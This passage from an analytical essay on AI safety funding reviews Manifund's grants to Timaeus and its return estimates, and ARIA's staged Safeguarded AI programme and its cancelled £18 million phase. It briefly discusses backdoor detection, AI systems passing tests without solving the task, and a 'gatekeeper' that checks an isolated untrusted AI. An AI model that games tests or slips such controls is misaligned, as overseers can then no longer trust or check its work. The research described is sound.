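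| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 | Other donors avoided the subject, and it covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek early |
| A 2024 survey of AI safety research | $9,000 | Fast, and drew in other donors |
| A confidential benchmark by Epoch AI | $200,000 | Little public detail, an established group, and a risk of speeding up AI progress |
| AI Safety & Society, a publishing platform | $250,000 | The regrantor ran the organisation that received the money |
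| SaferAI, a policy group | $100,000 | It had other funders and might be growing too fast |

Richardson's main complaint about the last three grants was that they didn't need this kind of funder. He did not claim that they had failed, and the platform had been running for only two weeks. His review is therefore better evidence of which grants suit regranting than of which ones worked.

He also admitted he was not well placed to judge whether developmental interpretability would succeed. He liked it because it was new, came with a detailed plan and a capable team, and would matter a lot if it was right. An earlier draft, Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, added that two respected researchers had endorsed the agenda and that it made sense to take their judgment into account.

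### From $143,000 to $7.6 million

Manifund (2026) asked what the regrantors would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up and they had bought shares. The calculation has four steps.

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Nearly all of it was Manifund's $143,200 and $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which directs money from a few wealthy donors.
2. Resolution received $160 million in 2026. Manifund credits 20% of this to Timaeus, or $32 million.
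3. $32 million is 53 times $599,700.
4. Manifund's stake would therefore have grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million. The whole programme had given away $5.2 million.

Manifund says it treats all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus sells the same fraction of its imaginary shares each year. If the fraction is constant, an organisation that raises 53 times as much is worth 53 times as much.

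Hoogland confirmed the merger in August 2026, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls the $160 million grant to Resolution its largest AI safety grant ever. But Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that only $108 million is certain. The other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs.

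The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a company sells new shares, the earlier investors own a smaller part of it. If donors had bought 20% of Timaeus each year, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have left the 2023 donors with 0.8³, or 51%, of their original stake.

| Version | Growth | Value of Manifund's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's own figures | 53× | $7.64M |
| Only the $108M base | 36× | $5.16M |
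| With 20% dilution a year | 27× | $3.91M |
| Base only, with dilution | 18× | $2.64M |
| Timaeus credited with 50% | 133× | $19.10M |
| Timaeus credited with 5% | 13× | $1.91M |

Either of the first two corrections alone brings the value of the stake below the $5.2 million that Manifund says it repaid. The assumption of one round a year probably understates the stake, because Manifund's regrantors funded Timaeus before SFF did and the earliest investors usually get the lowest price.

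The share of Resolution's funding credited to Timaeus matters most, and nobody can observe it. Resolution lists seven founders, four from Timaeus and three from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Manifund thought the split was about half and half, but chose 20% to be conservative because Coefficient Giving may have been paying largely for Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist. Coefficient Giving's announcement names Irving but not Timaeus. Resolution also pays for work that did not come from Timaeus, including that of the team described in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*.

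I would not put much weight on any row of the table, though, because the $32 million is a budget.

The $32 million is what the research is expected to cost, whereas an investor putting in that amount would be buying a claim on future profits. If Coefficient Giving had paid twice as much for the same work, the early grants would look twice as good by this measure. The return would still be 53-fold if Resolution spent all the money and discovered nothing.

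Investors also keep their gains even if someone else would have put up the money, whereas a donor has to ask what would have happened without the grant. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have found its later funding anyway, in which case the regrantors helped it start some months sooner. That could still be valuable if powerful AI is close, as Manifund argues, but it is much less than a 24% share of Timaeus's later success.

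### Why later funding might be good evidence

Even so, later funding has advantages as a measure of success. SFF's money arrived within months, whereas it may take years to tell whether the research succeeded. Funding can also be counted, and it is hard to fake because a funder that supports a weak group has less money for better ones. Later funders can also see evidence that outsiders can't, such as unpublished drafts and private references.

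Several organisations later funded Timaeus. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totalling $1,557,000 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and the Long-Term Future Fund and AISI also contributed. If each had examined the research independently, their agreement would be strong evidence of success.

The merger may be better evidence of Timaeus's success than the grants, because the researchers from AISI's alignment team were risking several years of their own careers. They had worked with Timaeus, and they cite that experience as one of their main reasons for the merger.

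### Three funders, one opinion

Agreement between funders is weaker evidence if they influence one another. Hoogland told Richardson he was "pretty sure" that Manifund's public backing had significantly helped Timaeus win later money from SFF and others. Manifund advertises this effect, and says that comments by Hubinger and another regrantor, Ryan Kidd, probably contributed. This influence may have been good for Timaeus, but it means Manifund can't treat SFF's grant as an independent check on its regrantors' judgment.

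Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 of 1,000 research directions are good, and that a funder supports 60% of the good ones and 30% of the others. The table shows how likely an outsider should think it is that a direction is good if three such funders have supported it.

| How the second and third funders decide | Good directions with three funders | Others with three funders | Chance that such a direction is good |
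|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 22 | 24 | 47% |
| Each copies the first half the time | 38 | 114 | 25% |
| Both always copy the first | 60 | 270 | 18% |

Three funders provide three signals only if they judge independently. If they all copy one judgment, the probability of success is the same 18% as if the first funder had acted alone. In that example success was worth $30 million, so a fourth funder should be willing to pay up to $14.1 million for a direction with three independent funders but only $5.5 million for one whose funders copied one judgment, even though the two look identical from outside.

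The funders of Timaeus were probably somewhere in between. Hubinger was its main regrantor, had mentored Hoogland, and was an adviser to Timaeus by the time it launched. In 2024 Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR AI, supported a second Timaeus project, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. He disclosed that he informally advised the group and that Hoogland worked from FAR AI's offices. He also wrote that he had not evaluated the research in depth and did not want others to defer to him on it. He based his support on the team, which he expected to change course if the approach was a dead end. When Manifund's Austin Chen approved the grant, he mentioned how excited the regrantors had been the year before.

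The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) process also makes its support harder to interpret. *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, from the round before the one that funded Timaeus, explains that the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. As with MIRI's reviewers, one person's enthusiasm is weaker evidence when several people had the chance to be enthusiastic.

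A $160 million grant also doesn't necessarily reflect many people's opinions. Coefficient Giving has sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Its largest grant may well have received more scrutiny than that, but Resolution went from first conversation to confirmation in six weeks.

### A rising supply of money

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A group that kept the same share of that budget would receive about six times as much in 2026 as in 2024. Coefficient Giving is spending more partly because it believes transformative AI may arrive soon, so many groups' budgets would grow even if their research had gone no better than expected.

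The supply of funding could change again for reasons unrelated to research. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. If those listings go well, almost every early grant in the field will look better by Manifund's measure. Comparing Timaeus with other groups that started in 2023 would remove much of this effect. Timaeus would probably still stand out, since few grants come close to Resolution's.

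The result also depends on the date of the comparison. Timaeus asked for $670,000 for its 2024 project and got $80,680, or 12%, so the original grant would have looked disappointing if judged by that response.

The measure could also change what regrantors choose. Manifund wants to give more money to regrantors who make good grants, and Kidd has acknowledged that the success of his projects probably affects his future as a regrantor. If success means later funding, the safest strategy is to fund what they expect Coefficient Giving to like. A commenter on Manifund's calculation went further and proposed that large funders repay small ones that had backed the same project first. Small funders often hold back when they expect a larger one to pay, and repayment would address that. But it would also reward them for predicting the large funder's opinion, even though their decisions are informative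 because they are willing to disagree with it.

### What would play the part of sales

Venture capitalists copy one another too, and a start-up's second funding round also shows only what investors think of it. But the company eventually has to sell something. Its investors get their money back only if another company buys it or the public buys its shares. Those buyers can look at its revenue, so investors who all copied the same mistake will lose money.

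Alignment research has no such customers. In the market Manifund imagines, its regrantors could have sold their stakes when Timaeus merged, but the buyer would have been another philanthropist who was also relying on opinion.

Use by other researchers is somewhat closer to sales than later funding is. Manifund's 2026 list of its best grants includes early support for Neuronpedia and SAE Lens, which many interpretability researchers use. But much of that use was for sparse autoencoders, which became popular well before anyone had shown that they beat simpler methods.

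A stricter measure of success than later funding would be an AI company changing how it trains its models because of the research, and finding that the models behave better in tests the researchers did not design. That hasn't happened yet. Resolution's founders wrote in 2026 that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had affected how deep learning works at the largest scale.

### The research so far

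Timaeus has results that don't depend on what funders think, although most of the available summary is its own. Its main tool is the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how far one can disturb a network's weights before its behaviour changes. A network that tolerates more disturbance has learned a simpler solution. By 2024 Timaeus and its collaborators had used the coefficient to detect phase transitions in very small models and stages of development in larger ones. In some of these stages, the coefficient fell substantially while the model's error, the usual measure of training progress, hardly changed. Later that year they extended the method to models with billions of parameters.

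Richardson thought this confirmed the agenda's central idea and settled the question of its viability. That seems a little generous, because Timaeus reported that larger models do not go through the sharp transitions seen in small ones. The theory still described how larger models develop, but the original hypothesis had become weaker. The results were a good reason to continue the research but gave much less reason to expect it to make AI systems safer.

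The 2024 project was meant to test practical uses. In the final report in August 2026, Hoogland acknowledged that Timaeus had not published its planned method for evaluating models, though some of the ideas fed into a later paper. Timaeus did not attempt the project on jailbreaks, and studied related questions instead. Work on why training favours simple solutions led to a position paper and then to a paper at ICML 2026 on correcting biases in *reward models*, which score an AI system's answers during training. Timaeus received only 12% of the money it had asked for and could hardly have finished all four projects, so the unfinished work is weak evidence against the agenda.

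The fourth project was to detect *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when a model sees a particular trigger. Timaeus never built a detector, but Hoogland reports that someone else independently proposed a similar project and got it to work, using a technique closely related to the one Timaeus had planned. Researchers can plant a backdoor themselves and check whether a detector finds it, so this kind of success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of Timaeus. A funder could now pay to compare the working detector with simpler ones on models that neither team has seen, for a tiny fraction of Resolution's grant.

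## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme: stopping before the results came in

Coefficient Giving paid for Resolution in one large award. A funder can instead pay for a research direction in stages and decide before each stage whether to continue. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the UK created to fund ambitious research, planned its Safeguarded AI programme this way. The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in December 2027. In 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million award before choosing a recipient, and it based that decision on evidence from outside its grants.

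### A gatekeeper for powerful AI

The programme originally aimed to let people use powerful AI systems without having to trust them. For an electricity grid, for example, experts with AI assistants would write a mathematical model of the grid and a *specification*, a precise statement of what counts as safe, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout. A powerful AI system, kept in isolation, would then design a controller and a proof that it meets the specification. A separate program would check the proof, and a more cautious backup controller would take over whenever the check failed. ARIA called this a "gatekeeper".

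The work had three parts, and ARIA could stop each partway. For mathematical tools, ARIA (2025) offered £14.2 million with a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months. For applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, ARIA (2024) offered ten teams £5.4 million and planned a second phase of £8.4 million.

The third part, machine learning, was to adapt leading AI models to four jobs: turning human knowledge into mathematical models, reasoning reliably from those models, proving that plans are safe, and training controllers. The April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), offered up to five teams a total of £1 million. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two full-time staff for three and a half months and one real task, writing a full proposal for the second phase. ARIA would then give one non-profit £18 million for 2026 and 2027, and the winner would report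 against technical milestones. ARIA hoped that paying for proposals would produce more careful ones and "help derisk" the large award, and it reserved the right to fund nobody.

### "What if we just stop it right now?"

ARIA announced on 28 November 2025 that it had cancelled the second phase. The programme director, David Dalrymple, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He had told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team. He now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the capabilities soon, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when the programme began. The chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

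Dalrymple recalled that applications were close to closing when the decision was made. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the June call for the second phase, set a deadline of 1 October. Unless ARIA extended it, the decision probably came about two months before the announcement.

Dalrymple's evidence was that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had found the same in its tests. He stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models, not a single result.

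### What an option to stop is worth

Staged funding lets the funder stop early, and the value of that option can be calculated. Suppose an £18 million project has a 40% chance of producing £60 million of benefit and otherwise produces nothing. Committing the whole sum at once gives an average net benefit of £6 million.

Now suppose the funder first sees an 80/10 signal, which is positive for 80% of good projects and 10% of the rest. Of 100 such projects, 38 get a positive signal, and 32 of those are good. Funding only the 38 costs £684 million and returns £1,920 million, a net gain of £12.36 million for each of the original 100. The option to stop adds £6.36 million per project.

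| When the signal arrives, and what the funder does | Value of the option |
|---|---|
| Before any of the £18M is spent; the funder always acts on it | £6.36M |
| Before any is spent; the funder stops after only half of the bad signals | £3.18M |
| After £9M is spent; the funder always acts on it | £0.78M |
| After £12M is spent | £0 |
| At any time; the funder carries on regardless | £0 |

The value falls quickly because stopping saves less as more of the money is spent, while the loss from mistakenly abandoning a good project stays the same. Once £12 million has been spent, paying for the rest is worthwhile even after a bad signal. This funder would have paid by default, so all of the value comes from bad signals, unlike in the first worked example.

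ARIA stopped at close to the ideal time, since it had committed at most £1 million to this part of the programme and none of the £18 million. But it might not have stopped then. Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection so late, although the April call had said that ARIA might fund nobody. Without his colleague's question, he might have read every application and then either rejected them all or persuaded himself that one should win.

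The table also leaves out how stopping affects applicants. Anyone could apply for the second phase, including teams the first phase had not funded. A full proposal ran to 30–50 pages and needed at least £3.6 million in conditional promises from other funders. Teams that did this work for a cancelled award may put less effort into the next call for proposals.

### What the first phase taught

ARIA could have learned from the first phase whether a credible team existed, but the phase was a poor test of whether the research would work. It didn't require any experiments, and of the 50 pages allowed, up to 40 were for the new organisation's governance, security and finances, and up to 10 were for the technical plan.

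Dalrymple may still have learned something from the teams. Each team could meet him and the programme's scientific director, Yoshua Bengio, at least twice, for about 90 minutes each time. If those meetings went badly, they may have contributed to his expectation that nobody would win. But the reason he gave was general AI progress, and METR would have published its measurements of that progress even if ARIA hadn't paid for any proposals.

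One application question, which was close to the issue that led ARIA to stop, asked teams to predict how their measures of progress would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. Another asked for a baseline using off-the-shelf tools. Good answers would have shown how much a dedicated team could add to the progress that was coming anyway, but ARIA stopped the selection before assessing them.

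So the cancellation is a good example of keeping an option open, but it only weakly illustrates learning from exploratory grants. ARIA gained from waiting while outside evidence arrived, which it could have done without paying anyone. The £1 million it spent meant that if AI progress had stalled in the summer of 2025, ARIA would have had several developed proposals to choose from and could have started on time.

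ARIA also dropped the £8.4 million second phase of the applications part, again because of outside events. The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way to release powerful AI than a general chatbot. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. In this part, though, the first-phase grants could still affect later funding. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and identified the most promising uses for the technology. ARIA let all the first-phase projects finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

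### Was the forecast right?

Dalrymple's forecast has held up well for proofs. Human experts used to need years to verify even small programs. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose team spent about 27 person-years on 9,300 lines of code (*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, 2026). Ammann also cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which off-the-shelf models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language but only 44% and 27% in two others.

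The results of 2026 were much stronger. Ammann describes how, early in the year, a team used general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving to rebuild zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs came to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). If ARIA had gone ahead, its £18 million team would by then have been less than halfway through its two years.

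Anthropic worked with Theorem, a company that specialises in formal verification, so its result was not quite progress "by default". But the collaboration didn't need an £18 million public award.

But proving things was only one of the four jobs. The grid controller also needs models of the weather and electricity demand, which a proof about a software library does not. The 2026 results therefore provide little evidence about whether general models can turn expert knowledge into trustworthy models of the physical world, or train controllers that come with guarantees. Vilkinsons (2026), in *Safeguarded AI*, notes that ARIA has stepped back from machine learning for world models and argues that the question still matters. He has an interest in the answer because he runs HASH, a company that builds such models and receives money from the programme, but the proof results don't contradict him.

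General AI progress also can't provide the organisation ARIA had wanted, a secure non-profit with a board answerable to the public interest. That part of the plan lapsed for a different reason. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Even a perfect forecast would not be enough to justify the decision, because ARIA also had to compare the project with other uses of the money. It moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools because it expected better AI models to make those tools more useful and a specialised model less useful. Nobody will know what the cancelled team would have achieved, just as nobody knows what applicants the NIH turned down would have done with its grants. ARIA could still test part of the forecast cheaply by running current models on the measures that applicants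 proposed in 2025.

### Fast verdicts from a proof checker

Dalrymple also wanted to move the programme towards areas with faster feedback. He had come to expect AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed results sooner, and software can be tested much faster than a power grid. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a proof that it works.

A proof checker gives about the best feedback a funder could ask for. It is a small program, called a *kernel*, that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A proof covers every input a program might receive, while ordinary tests try only some of them. An AI system can learn to pass tests without solving the problem, but Dalrymple points out that this is much harder with a kernel. The funder doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, or to find twelve reviewers who may share the same tastes.

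But the kernel checks only the property someone wrote down. The zlib proof is a valuable guarantee, but it would also hold for a program that returned the file uncompressed. No competent team would make that mistake, but omissions in a specification for a power grid would be much harder to notice.

A checker can therefore have a false-positive rate near zero for "this property holds" and a much higher one for "this system is safe". As AI takes over the writing of proofs, mistakes are more likely to survive in the specification and the assumptions. Ammann identifies these in the revised plan as the parts that people must audit most carefully. Judging them takes expert opinion, which did not settle the MIRI dispute either.

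ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the May 2026 call, assigns "Blue Teams" to build verified software and a "Red Team" to try to break the finished product, in eight-week cycles. At the 20% annual rate of loss used earlier, information loses about 3% of its value over an eight-week wait, compared with 67% over five years. A successful attack would also expose a bad specification, which the proof checker can't detect. A failed attack is weaker evidence, since the attackers may have missed the same flaw as the builders.

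### Choosing questions because they are quick to answer

The programme was originally meant to find out whether people could safely use a powerful, untrusted AI system to run critical infrastructure. It now has real tests, but they test whether AI can help to prove that software and hardware are secure. A funder would learn very little from a verified firewall about how to guarantee the behaviour of an AI system that acts in the physical world, even though the firewall could be worth far more than £18 million to the people it protects.

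Speed was only one of ARIA's reasons for the change. AI had become very good at finding security flaws, and Ammann argues that patching them one at a time leaves defenders permanently behind. If she is right, there is a strong case for the new projects based on their direct value, regardless of what funders learn from them. But a funder that rewards quick verdicts risks gradually abandoning questions that can't be answered quickly, while its record looks better every year. ARIA has some protection against this because it still funds slow work. Its *Funded projects* listed at least 11 mathematical theory projects as active in September 2026.

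AI could lengthen the wait for answers to questions that are slow to settle if it produces ideas faster than people can test them. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a year, and AI raises its supply of new ideas from 10 a year to 15. After three years, 15 ideas are waiting, and a new one waits a year and a half before it is tested. The laboratory could still be better off, because it can pick the most promising ideas from a longer list.

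The effect of AI progress on how soon alignment research can be judged should depend on the kind of test the research needs. AI can now write proofs of a kind that used to take experts years, and a proof assistant's kernel checks them mechanically. Experiments on today's models also go faster when AI writes the code. But a method meant for much more capable systems can't be fully tested until those systems exist. Faster AI progress would allow that test sooner but leave less time to act on the result.

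### Where the programme stands

By December 2026 the programme had two parts, tools and applications. The tools were fully funded by May. For applications, ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. Proposals were due on 1 July, so the teams have had a few months at most. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser.

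ARIA is still accepting proposals from Blue Teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and the latest round closed on 31 October. According to the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA reviews applications in quarterly batches and may make no awards in a given batch. Ammann's plan leaves open whether AI will have advanced enough by 2027 to justify another call, this one for applications beyond cybersecurity.
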